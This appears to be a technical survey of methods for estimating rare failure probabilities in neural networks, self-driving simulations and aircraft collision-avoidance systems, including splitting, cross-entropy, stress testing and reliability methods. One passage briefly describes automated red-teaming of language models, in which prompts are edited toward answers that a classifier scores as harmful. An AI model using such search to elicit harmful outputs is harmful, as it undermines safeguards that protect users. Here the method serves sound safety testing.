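In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested splitting on a problem where the right answers were partly known. A small neural network takes six numbers that describe the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. Researchers in formal verification had specified 500 properties for this network and proved that it could violate 172 of them but not the other 328.

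Webb and colleagues ran splitting on all 500 cases, with 10,000 samples per level, 10% survival and 1,000 MCMC steps per copy. It found a violation in all 172 cases proven to have one and returned zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain Monte Carlo. The two methods gave matching estimates for the more common violations, but plain Monte Carlo missed 8 of the rarest even with 10 billion samples. The proofs show only that those 8 violations exist, so there is no independent check on the probabilities splitting gave for them.

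Splitting needs a stopping rule for properties that can't fail, because it would otherwise keep creating ever closer levels forever. The running estimate can only go down as levels are added, so the tester can stop and report zero once it drops below a chosen minimum. A reported zero therefore doesn't prove that failure is impossible.

Webb and colleagues varied the settings and found that keeping 25% or 50% of the samples biased the estimates for the rarer violations, even though a high survival rate has a theoretical advantage. Keeping 10% was a good compromise. The number of MCMC steps made little difference at 10% but mattered at the higher rates.

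The second set of experiments measured how often a random change to an image alters the label a network gives it. For small pictures of handwritten digits, 250 steps per copy gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Colour photographs, with about four times as many input values, needed more steps for comparable results. On a network with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain Monte Carlo and took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while 5 million plain samples took about an hour.

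Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier's failure probability as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For changes of up to 0.3, failures started to become more common again after about 20 rounds of training. A yes-or-no answer could easily have hidden this increase. The competing method, which tries to prove that no failure exists near a given image, ran out of memory for changes of up to 0.3.

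### A test on simulated motorway traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a much larger problem. They simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California, with one self-driving car and five other vehicles. A test case consists of the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, plus 404 weights of a neural network that controls the other drivers' behavior. They trained this network to imitate human drivers in traffic videos from the US Department of Transportation. The safety score is the shortest time to collision during the run.

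With this many variables, importance weights easily become unmanageable, so O'Kelly and colleagues allowed the proposal to move only slightly. For example, the mean of each of the 404 driver-model weights could shift by at most 0.01. This limit also kept the other drivers' behavior reasonably human. Under the final proposal, other vehicles tended to box in the self-driving car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo, depending on the driving system and the threshold.

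The cross-entropy method's gain in accuracy over plain runs was uneven. For a car that steers by lidar (laser range-finding) and a threshold of 0.14 seconds, 1.3 million plain runs gave a failure rate of 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs each, the cross-entropy method gave 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9, and plain runs gave 20 in a million with a standard error of 14.1. At a looser threshold of 0.20 seconds, where about one run in 540 failed, the two methods had almost the same standard error.

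Learning the proposal for the lidar car also took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If all 600,000 runs had gone into plain Monte Carlo, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.6 in a million, roughly half that of the cross-entropy method. So for this car and threshold, learning the proposal took more runs than it saved.

The method did better on a second car, which steers by camera and takes about 15 times as long to simulate. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the first car and learned a proposal in 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, a further 50,000 runs using this proposal gave a standard error of 1.8 in 100,000, compared with 4.6 in 100,000 for 50,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. Adding another 20,000 plain runs, to match the number used for learning, would have reduced the plain Monte Carlo error to no less than 2.9 in 100,000.

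### Sampling in a simpler space

More recent methods try to make the failure region easier to reach by changing the coordinates. A normalising flow is a neural network that learns a reversible mapping between a complicated distribution and a standard normal one. The space of the normal distribution is called the latent space. Sinha and colleagues had already used flows in neural bridge sampling, a method related to splitting and discussed later. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow to run the cross-entropy method in latent space.

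One adaptive method first trains a normalizing flow on the outcomes of many ordinary simulations, such as a vehicle's final position and heading. It then draws an ellipsoid around known failures in the flow's latent space and scores each sample by its distance from the ellipsoid. The cross-entropy method uses this score to look for a proposal distribution whose samples fall inside the ellipsoid, and the flow converts those samples back into realistic outcomes. A bell curve fitted in the original space puts many of its samples where outcomes rarely fall, such as the gap between two failure modes.

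Kruse and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot, a racing car drifting round a corner, and an F-16 with an automatic system that keeps it from hitting the ground. The table gives the average error of the estimated failure probability. The last column gives the error from applying the plain Monte Carlo formula to the simulations that trained the flow.

| System | True failure rate | Cross-entropy in latent space | Cross-entropy in original space | Typical error from counting failures in the training runs |
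|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.72% | 46% too high | 92% too low | 4% |
| Racing car | 0.62% | 4% too low | 96% too low | 2% |
| F-16 | 0.43% | 61% too low | 100% too low | 1.5% |

Moving to latent space clearly helped, and it reduced the number of samples, from 900,000 to 400,000 for the F-16. But these failures are common enough that the training runs contain hundreds or thousands of them, and counting them would have given a better estimate in all three cases. The method might be useful for much rarer failures, which the experiments didn't include, or if the tester later changes the definition of failure, since the same flow can be reused.

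The F-16 result also shows that close agreement between repeated estimates doesn't mean they are accurate. Over 20 repetitions, the latent-space estimates had an average error of −61% and varied around it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Why a pass or fail isn't enough

All of these methods need a safety score with many possible values. Suppose the simulator reports only 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p is one in a million. The first 1,000 test cases will almost certainly all score 1, so the cross-entropy method can't use the scores to pick out an elite 10%. If it keeps them all, the refitted proposal is the nominal distribution again, apart from random variation. Splitting has the same problem. Every sample survives the first cut, so the first factor is 1 and the copies still follow the nominal distribution. Neither method makes progress until a failure turns up by chance,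 which takes a million runs on average.

Many pass-or-fail tests have an underlying quantity that measures how close a case is to failing. For collisions, Corso and colleagues mention the miss distance, which is how close two vehicles came to each other. For an image classifier, Webb and colleagues compare the network's output for the correct label with its highest output for any wrong label. The classifier fails when the wrong label's output is higher, and until then a smaller gap means it is closer to failing. In a version of splitting for language models, described in a later section, the samples move through the model's internal activations.

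For more complicated requirements, engineers can write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, and calculate by how much a run satisfied it. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At each moment the margin is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and the score is the smallest margin during the flight. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate such a score. If the closest the aircraft come horizontally is 2,000 feet, the score is 1,500 whether they stay 50 or 500 feet apart vertically, so the score gives the search no information about height until they come much closer horizontally.

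The cross-entropy method and splitting use only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the tester scores a miss by its distance in metres or by the logarithm of that distance. But the scores do have to rank events sensibly. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated the time to collision from the centre of the car and stopped each simulation when the car's body hit something. The centre of a car is closer to its sides than to its bumpers, so sideswipes got lower scores than head-on or rear-end crashes, and the events counted as dangerous at the strictest thresholds included many sideswipes.

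## What can a search for the worst case establish?

A tester who wants only the worst case can follow near misses as the adaptive methods do, without tracking how far the sampling has moved from the nominal distribution. This makes the search simpler, but the resulting test case comes without an estimate of the failure probability.

Such a search can have either of two objectives. Falsification tools usually minimise the safety score f(x), whatever the nominal probability of x. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest nominal probability p0(x). In the two-corner example, these objectives lead to different test cases. The score falls without limit as |x1| and x2 grow, so there is no worst case until the tester bounds the domain. If both variables must lie between −5 and 5, the lowest score is −5, at (5, 5) and (−5, 5). The most probable failures are still (3, 3)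 and (−3, 3), where the nominal density is about 9 million times as high as at the lowest-scoring points.

### Minimising the safety score

Simulated annealing, one of the standard methods that Corso and colleagues describe, is a random walk over test cases. The tester makes a random change to x, giving x′, and runs the system on x′. If x′ fails, the search ends. If not, the walk always moves to x′ when its score is lower than that of x, and otherwise moves there with a probability that shrinks as the score of x′ rises. Occasional moves to higher scores let the walk escape from a local minimum, where every small change raises the score even though lower scores exist elsewhere.

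Simulated annealing, unlike the Metropolis–Hastings walk used in multilevel splitting, does not use the nominal probabilities of x and x′, so the points it visits most often may be extremely rare in use.

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of test cases, combine those with the lowest scores and make random changes to the results. Other methods build a failure step by step. A rapidly exploring random tree, borrowed from robot motion planning, picks a random target state and extends the nearest branch of already simulated states towards it. This requires a measure of distance between states, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that the choice of measure is unclear when a state has many variables of different types and scales.

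A search can use gradients, which show how the score changes with each input, to change the inputs in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Researchers often find adversarial examples this way, by making small changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it. Sinha and colleagues distinguish this from falsification mainly by the domain searched. Adversarial examples typically stay within a fixed distance of one data point, while falsification considers everything that the nominal distribution covers. Automated red-teaming applies the same idea to language models. A program writes or edits prompts, a classifier scores the answers for harm, and the program builds on the prompts whose answers scored worst.

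### Looking for the most probable failure

Lee and colleagues argue that in many settings a failure is almost always reachable, so finding one is not very informative. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid a collision. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

A test case here is a series of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, one for each time step, such as gusts of wind or the actions of other pilots. Its nominal probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each given the state of the simulation at the time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn by trial and error to maximise a total reward. The reward has three parts:

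- At each step, the logarithm of that disturbance's probability.
- At the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus.
- At the end of a run that doesn't fail, a penalty equal to the miss distance.

If the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, any failing run scores higher than any safe one. Once the search has found a failure, it can improve the score only by finding a more probable one, because the score doesn't depend on how severe a failure is.

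Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had the software only as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the search couldn't set the disturbances directly. Instead, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, because the same seeds always reproduce the same flight. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. On each pass it follows the branches that have given the best results, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, then adds a new branch and completes the flight with random seeds. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search reached, with less effort.

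Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations for encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic and ran 2,000 simulations from each. In 18 of the 100 situations, the search found a near mid-air collision, meaning a breach of the separation rule in the previous section. The researchers sorted these 18 cases by hand. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond to the first instruction. In others, an aircraft turned unusually fast, or a pilot initially manoeuvred against the instruction.

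The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search could choose the pilots' manoeuvres. Nearly 6 million simulated encounters with a different ACAS X prototype gave a rate of 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, about a thousandth of 18%.

Lee and colleagues also give one of the encounters a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which they describe as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. The value of a density depends on the units of its variables. If such a density covered one vertical speed, in feet per second, for each of the encounter's 36 seconds, restating the speeds in metres per second would multiply it by 3.28³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. The density would then be about 20, although the flight would be just as likely as before. Such a density can rank two flights with the same variables and length, but it doesn't give the probability of either.

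### Finding a failure, and finding none

A successful search shows that the system can fail. It also proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the lowest score found or, if the search was for the most probable failure, that this failure is at least as probable as the one found. If test cases are discrete, the failure probability p is also at least the probability of any single known failure. For example, if failure means that two dice total three, finding that a one followed by a two fails shows that p is at least 1/36, which is half its true value. With continuous variables, any single test case has probability zero, so finding one failure doesn't give a positive lower bound on p.

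An unsuccessful search does not by itself prove that failure is impossible. In the other 82 encounters, the search found no near-collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from the starting situation or the algorithm had missed one.

A search can miss failures that are not rare. Suppose that x is a standard normal variable and the system fails when x is between 1 and 1.1, which happens in 2.3% of uses. Everywhere else, the safety score falls gently as x decreases. A search that starts at 0 and follows the score downward moves away from the failure region and never finds it, however many steps it takes. In contrast, 130 random draws of x have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

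The rule of three still applies when the scores are misleading, provided that they don't influence where the random draws fall. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also works when some runs fail. If k of N runs fail, the upper limit on the failure probability is the largest p at which k or fewer failures would still have, say, a 5% chance. For small p, this limit is about 3/N with no failures, 4.7/N with one and 6.3/N with two.

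The choice of formula matters when failures are rare. For a series of runs without a failure, Corso and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a limited range. Because this bound contains p² instead of p, it requires 1.8 million clean runs to show that p is at most one in a thousand with 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

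A search that starts from random points does support a loose upper bound on p. Suppose a tester draws N starting points independently from P0, runs a search from each, and finds no failure. Then, with 95% confidence, the search would reach a failure from less than a fraction 3/N of nominal starting points. That fraction includes every starting point that is itself a failure, so p is also below 3/N. N plain runs without a failure would give the same bound, even if each search used 2,000 simulations.

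### Where search has the advantage

When failures are very rare and the score is a good guide, finding one by search takes far less computation than random testing. In the two-corner example, a descent that starts near the centre and moves 0.1 at a time reaches a failure in about 60 steps, while random testing takes 274,000 runs on average. If the corners were ten times as far out, the descent would still take only about 600 steps, even if p were too small for any feasible amount of sampling.

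The search's advantage over random sampling is much smaller when failures are merely uncommon. Lee and colleagues' 100 searches used about 200,000 simulations. At a rate of 1.7 in 10,000, the same number of random encounters would include about 35 near-collisions. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from a different prototype and the search returned at most one failure per starting situation. But random sampling would also have produced each kind of failure in proportion to its probability under the nominal model.

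A search returns a concrete failure that engineers can replay, study and repair. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers during the system's development. They also adapted the method to compare two systems by running both on the same seeds and rewarding the search for finding flights in which only one fails. This suits regression testing, where developers want to know whether a new version has introduced a weakness.

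Minimising the score also doesn't require a nominal distribution, which may be hard to specify for a new product. If a requirement forbids a behaviour entirely, such as a control program commanding full thrust on the ground, one counterexample proves a violation, however improbable it is. One counterexample is also enough to show that a system is vulnerable to a deliberate attacker, who can choose the improbable input.

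It is dangerous to treat the repaired failures as the whole problem. According to Dietrich and colleagues, falsification usually covers a limited part of the failure space. In the two-corner example, fixing the right-hand corner removes only half of p, but a search that always starts on the right would then find no more failures.

### When can a search rule failures out?

A failed search is evidence of safety if the method is guaranteed to find any failure that exists. Complete verification is one way to get this guarantee, but engineers often have to settle for verifying a simplified model or only part of a large system. Lee and colleagues point out that when a theorem prover fails to produce a proof, the question remains open.

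A search can also establish the worst case if the safety score is known to be convex, meaning that along a straight line between any two test cases, the score never rises above the straight line between their scores. Any local minimum of a convex score is also a global minimum, so a descent that can no longer improve has found the worst case. The failure region of a convex score is convex too, which means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Under a standard normal distribution, a convex failure region has exactly one most probable failure, the point nearest the centre, and a local search can find it. The failure region in the two-corner example isn't convex, because the line from one corner to the other passes through safe cases. A search there can settle on either corner without revealing the other. For a driving simulator, nobody is likely to know that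 the score is convex.

The tester can also cover the domain with a dense grid if there is a known limit on how quickly the score changes. Suppose a system has two variables and its score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A grid with one point per unit square leaves no test case more than 0.71 from a grid point. If the lowest score on the grid is −2, no score in the covered area can be below −2.71, so with a failure threshold of −3, the system cannot fail there.

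If the grid covers the square from −5 to 5 and the variables are standard normal, the nominal probability of falling outside it is only about 1.1 in a million, so the guarantee also proves that p is no higher than that. This takes only 100 runs with two variables. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) gives the number as 10^d for d variables, so ten variables need 10 billion runs, and the 100 gust variables of the rocket would need 10¹⁰⁰. The greatest distance to the nearest grid point also grows. It is √d/2, or 1.6 with ten variables and 5 with 100, so the scores have to clear the threshold by a much wider margin.

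### One most probable failure, four failure probabilities

Suppose that a search does find the most probable failure, and a proof confirms it. How much does this reveal about p? Take ten independent standard normal variables and four systems with different failure regions:

| The system fails when | Failure probability p |
|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 4 and the other nine variables all lie between −0.1 and 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
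| x1 ≥ 4 (a half-space) | 3.2 in 100,000 |
| x1² + x2² ≥ 16 (everything outside a circle) | 3.4 in 10,000 |
| x1² + x2² + … + x10² ≥ 16 (everything outside a ball) | 10% |

In all four systems, failures start at distance 4 from the centre, and no failure is more probable than (4, 0, …, 0). A search could return that point with the same density for every system, even though the last system fails about once in ten uses and the first almost never fails.

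The difference comes from how much of the space lies at distance 4 or more. The square of a standard normal variable averages 1, so with ten variables the squared distance from the centre averages 10. A typical draw is therefore about 3.2 from the centre, and a distance of 4 is not unusual. The half-space includes only draws that are far out in one particular direction, and these are much rarer.

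A proof that no failure lies closer than 4 does limit p to at most the probability in the last row. This limit is 10% with ten variables but practically 100% with 100 variables, because more than 99% of draws then lie in a shell between 8 and 12 from the centre. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) notes that the engineers Katafygiotis and Zuev called this shell the "Important Ring", and warns that in very high dimensions the area around the nearest failure may not contribute most of the failure probability.

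### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers have nevertheless calculated failure probabilities from the nearest failure since the 1970s. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) calls their technique, the first-order reliability method, a standard solution in the field, mainly because of its low cost. It has four steps:

1. Convert the variables into independent standard normal ones. If a load has a 1% chance of exceeding 40 tonnes, for example, 40 tonnes becomes 2.33, which a standard normal variable also exceeds 1% of the time.
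2. Find the failure nearest to the centre, called the design point, and its distance β from the centre.
3. Replace the true boundary of the failure region with a flat one that passes through the design point, at right angles to the line from the centre.
4. Take the probability beyond the flat boundary, Φ(−β), as the estimate of p.

The last step is simple because the standard normal distribution is the same in every direction. The tester can rotate the axes so that the flat boundary lies at x1 = β, and the probability that x1 exceeds β is then Φ(−β) for any number of variables.

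*Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) shows how little computation this can take. In one example, the search took six iterations to find a design point at β = 2.74, which gives a failure probability of 3.07 in 1,000. In another, it took seven iterations to find one at β = 3.56, which gives a probability of 1.83 in 10,000. An iteration can require several runs, but for a relative error of 10%, plain Monte Carlo would need about 33,000 runs in the first example and 550,000 in the second.

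This accuracy depends on the flat boundary in step 3. For the four systems in the table, β is 4 and the estimate is 3.2 in 100,000. It is exact for the half-space, but about ten times too low for the circle, 3,000 times too low for the ball, and nearly 8 billion times too high for the narrow sliver in the first row. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) states that the estimate is an upper limit on p if the failure region is convex, because a convex region lies entirely on the far side of the flat boundary. This limit applies to the sliver, but the outside of a ball isn't convex, so the estimate there can be too low.

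The method also misses any failure mode that has its own design point. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) contains an example with a curved boundary and two such points, at distances of about 2.91 and 3.09. Using both gives an estimate of 2.82 in 1,000, 7% below the 3.02 in 1,000 from 100 million random samples. Using the nearer point alone would give 1.83 in 1,000, about 40% too low. The tester has to know that a second point exists. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) also notes that the search for a design point relies on the score falling towards the nearest failure.

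With many variables, a boundary can be nearly flat around the design point and still give a poor estimate. Suppose there are 100 standard normal variables and the system fails when

x1 + (x2² + x3² + … + x100²)/80 ≥ 4

The design point is again (4, 0, …, 0). Changing one of the other variables from 0 to 1 lowers the value of x1 needed for a failure only from 4 to 3.99. But in a typical draw, the squares of the other 99 variables add up to about 99, which lowers the value needed to 2.76. The true failure probability is about 0.33%, roughly 100 times the first-order estimate.

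The second-order reliability method corrects for this kind of curvature. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) traces it to Karl Breitung's work of 1984. In its usual form, the method multiplies Φ(−β) by 1/√(1 − βκ) for each direction along the boundary. The curvature κ in each direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the boundary, and it is positive if the boundary bends around the centre. In the example with 100 variables, κ is 1/40, so each factor is 1.05, but 99 of them multiply to 184. The corrected estimate is 0.58%, less than twice the true value. For the circle in the table, κ is 1/4, and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

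The nearest failure can give a good estimate of the failure probability when there are few variables, the boundary is smooth and nearly flat, and the tester has found every design point that matters. Engineers can often check these conditions for bridges and slopes. For a simulated driver, the boundary depends on how neural networks and other road users behave, and nobody knows its shape in advance.

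### Why samples pushed downhill can't simply be counted

Another way to estimate a probability with a search would be to draw many samples from P0, move each one in the direction in which the score falls fastest, and count the failures. An unweighted count would depend on how far the samples were moved. To estimate p, the tester needs the importance weights, which require knowing the density q of the moved samples.

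In one dimension, a step of size η moves x to y = x − ηf′(x), where f′ is the slope of the score. If the slope is the same everywhere, all samples move by the same amount, and the result is the shifted bell curve used earlier to estimate the chance of exceeding 4. If the slope varies, neighbouring samples move by different amounts. Two samples that were a tiny distance apart end up 1 − ηf″(x) times as far apart, where f″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Where they move closer together, the density rises in proportion:

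q(y) = p0(x)/|1 − ηf″(x)|

For example, if f″ = 1 and η = 0.5, the samples end up half as far apart and the density doubles. If several starting points reach the same y, their densities add up, so the tester has to find all of them.

With d variables, the second derivatives form a d-by-d matrix called the Hessian, H. The correction factor becomes |det(I − ηH)|, the factor by which the push stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. For the rocket's 100 variables, the matrix has 5,050 different entries, and the tester needs all of them for every sample at every step. Sinha and colleagues consider this an unacceptable amount of computation for problems with many variables and for simulations that unfold over time.

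In the two-corner example, the Hessian doesn't help, however much computation we spend on it. Only the smaller of |x1| and x2 affects the score. If x2 is smaller, the sample moves up until x2 equals |x1|. The two then alternate as the smaller value, and the sample zigzags outwards along the line x2 = |x1|. All the samples that started on the right end up on one line, and those that started on the left end up on another.

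After 600 steps of 0.01, about 75% of the samples are in the failure region, although the true failure probability is 3.6 in a million. The score's second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the creases, where x2 = |x1| or x1 = 0 and the derivatives don't exist. The correction factor is therefore 1, as if the push had caused no distortion, because all the squeezing happens at the creases. Sinha and colleagues advise against using simple gradient steps for estimation when a score has such creases, unless the tester can account for the change in volume.

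Weights can't correct this count. As the steps get smaller, the samples collapse onto two lines with zero area and zero nominal probability. Nearly every failure in the two corners lies off those lines, where the push leaves no samples to weight.

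## How can gradients and search serve an estimate of probability?

A tester can use a search to decide where to sample and still estimate the failure probability, provided that the calculation accounts for the nominal distribution. One way is to use the search to choose a proposal, draw new test cases from it at random, and weight the failures as usual. The importance weights depend only on the nominal distribution and the proposal, not on how the tester found it. A poor search makes the estimate less accurate, but it is still right on average as long as the support condition holds. Another way is to use gradients inside a Markov chain, where an acceptance rule like the one in multilevel splitting keeps the samples in their nominal proportions.

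### A bell curve for each likely failure

In the two-corner example, a search for the most probable failures can find (3, 3) and (−3, 3). The tester can then flip a coin before each draw to choose one of these points, and sample from a bell curve centred on it. About a quarter of the draws are failures, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 1,800 draws, compared with 27 million for plain Monte Carlo.

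This requires finding both points, but an ordinary descent stops at whichever one it reaches. The cross-entropy method doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the method's estimates become less stable when there are several failure modes.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, give a procedure that finds every point the proposal needs when the system is a neural network or a random forest (a weighted average of decision trees). The inputs must be normally distributed. For independent standard normal inputs, the steps are:

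1. Find the failure nearest to the centre of the nominal distribution.
2. Draw a flat boundary through it, at right angles to the line from the centre, and set aside everything on the far side.
3. Find the nearest failure in what remains, and repeat until no failures remain.

The points found this way are the dominating points. In the two-corner example, the first search might return (3, 3), which excludes every test case with x1 + x2 ≥ 6 from later searches. That region includes the whole right-hand corner but only a remote part of the left-hand one, so the next search returns (−3, 3). The two excluded regions together cover every failure.

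The flat cuts limit how large the weights can be. When the proposal is a bell curve centred at a dominating point, no failure beyond that point's cut has a larger weight than the point itself. In the two-corner example, with an equal mixture of two bell curves, the largest possible weight is 2e⁻⁹, about 68 times p. The dominating points resemble the design points of the first-order reliability method, but here they only determine where the proposal is centred, and the draws measure the shape of the failure region.

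The searches also have to be exhaustive, because the procedure ends only when no failures remain. Bai and colleagues can search exhaustively because their models are piecewise linear. A typical unit in such a network outputs the larger of its input and zero. If a yes-or-no variable records which of the two each unit outputs, the rest of the network is a linear formula. Mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation that handles such variables, can then find the nearest failure and prove that no nearer one exists. The computation can become infeasible for large models, but for a network with two inputs and up to 200 neurons, finding the first point took less than half a second.

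Bai and colleagues prove that as the threshold becomes stricter, the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows no faster than a polynomial in the threshold. With plain Monte Carlo, it grows exponentially. The proof covers models with a finite number of linear pieces whose inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normals. If a system fails everywhere outside a circle, any finite number of straight cuts leaves some failures near the circle uncovered, so the procedure would never end.

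Even a small model can have many dominating points. Bai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate gamma rays from background cosmic rays in telescope data. They added random noise to the ten features of a correctly classified case and estimated how often the noise changed the classification. A random forest with ten trees had 53 dominating points, and a network with 40 hidden neurons had 217. With 50,000 draws, both estimates had narrow confidence intervals.

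The proposal gives every dominating point an equal share of the draws. If nearly all of p lies around one of the 217 points, the tester may need about 217 times as many draws as with a single bell curve centered at that point. Bai and colleagues mention that better shares could improve efficiency, but don't pursue this.

### Learning from weaker agents

Exact search needs a formula for the whole system, which a driving simulator doesn't provide. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) instead tried learning where failures were likely. They tested a simulated racing driver, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The tests reported only pass or fail, so the cross-entropy method and splitting had no near misses to guide them. After training for 300,000 episodes, the typical humanoid agent fell about once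 in 110,000, so learning to predict its falls from its own failures would have taken far more episodes than training it.

Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network on failures recorded during the agents' training, when earlier versions had failed much more often. The network predicts how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition at a given stage of training. To find a failure, the researchers drew many starting conditions from the nominal distribution and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent failed. This took 5 episodes instead of 1,000 for the median driving agent, and 33 instead of 110,000 for the median humanoid. The median reductions were 198-fold for the driving agents and 3,100-fold for the humanoids.

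They used the same network to build a proposal for importance sampling. The starting condition x doesn't fully determine the outcome, because the agent and the simulator also behave randomly. Let h(x) be the probability of failure from x. The mean square of the weighted scores is then

Σ p0(x)² · h(x)/q(x)

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p0(x) · √h(x). Compared with its nominal probability, a starting condition that leads to failure 1% of the time therefore gets a tenth as many draws as one that always does, rather than a hundredth. In practice, the tester draws x from the nominal distribution and keeps it with probability √h(x), using the network's prediction for h. This is cheap because the simulator runs only on the cases that the tester keeps.

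The number of episodes required fell by a much smaller factor for estimation than for search. A search can stop after one failure of any kind, while an estimate has to cover all of them. Uesato and colleagues report that getting within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent (a 14-fold reduction) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (a 34-fold reduction).

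The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If training introduces a new failure mode to which the network assigns a probability near zero, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside this method and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation.

The researchers also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. Plain Monte Carlo found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those versions. The learned proposal helped the researchers select a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

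### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues developed neural bridge sampling to use the gradient of the safety score throughout the estimate. It works in stages like multilevel splitting, but it applies a gradual penalty, called an exponential barrier, to samples above a level instead of discarding them all.

Let m(x) = max(f(x) − γ, 0) be the margin, which measures how far a test case is from failing. It is zero for every failure. With barrier strength β, the samples follow a distribution proportional to

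ρ(x) = p0(x) · e^(−βm(x))

At β = 0, ρ is the nominal distribution. As β increases, test cases with large margins become rarer, until only failures remain. Let Z(β) be the total of ρ over all test cases, which equals the nominal average of e^(−βm). It starts at 1 and falls towards p.

In the earlier example, a standard normal variable fails by exceeding 4. Below 4, the margin is 4 − x, and ρ has the shape of a bell curve centred at β, as in exponential tilting. Above 4, ρ is the unchanged tail of the nominal distribution. The barrier therefore doesn't push samples far past the threshold, which was the problem with a bell curve centred at 8.

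**Choosing the stages.** The tester doesn't need to know suitable values of β in advance. The current samples give a rough estimate of how much Z would fall for any larger β, without new simulator runs. The tester picks the largest β at which Z keeps at least a chosen fraction of its current value, such as 10%. In the last stage, the tester picks β so that a chosen share of the samples, such as half, should be failures. With these settings and very large samples, the example has five stages after the nominal one:

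| Barrier strength β | Z(β) | Samples that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.03% |
| 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 2.50 | 0.001 | 3.2% |
| 5.52 | 0.0001 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.000063 | 50% |

Multiplying the last value of Z by the share of failures gives p, about 3.2 in 100,000.

**Moving the samples.** At each stage, the tester first resamples the population, copying samples with small margins more often. The copies then move by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that treats a test case as a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is −ln ρ(x), so the ball tends to roll towards more probable test cases. For a standard normal nominal distribution, one move works as follows:

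1. Give the ball a random momentum v from a standard normal distribution.
2. If the test case isn't a failure, subtract (ε/2) · β · ∇f(x) from v, where ε is the step size and ∇f is the gradient of the safety score. This pushes the ball towards lower scores.
3. Let the ball roll under the nominal distribution alone, which takes it to x cos ε + v sin ε. Update its momentum to v cos ε − x sin ε.
4. Apply the push from step 2 again at the new position.
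5. Add the height and ½|v|² to get the energy, and compare it with the energy before the move. Accept the move if the energy has fallen or stayed the same. If it has risen by an amount E, accept with probability e^(−E).

The barrier strength sets the balance between exploration and descent. In the example, the nominal distribution pulls the ball back towards zero with a force of x, while the barrier pushes it outwards with a force of β. When β is below 4, the two forces cancel at x = β, the centre of the bell curve.

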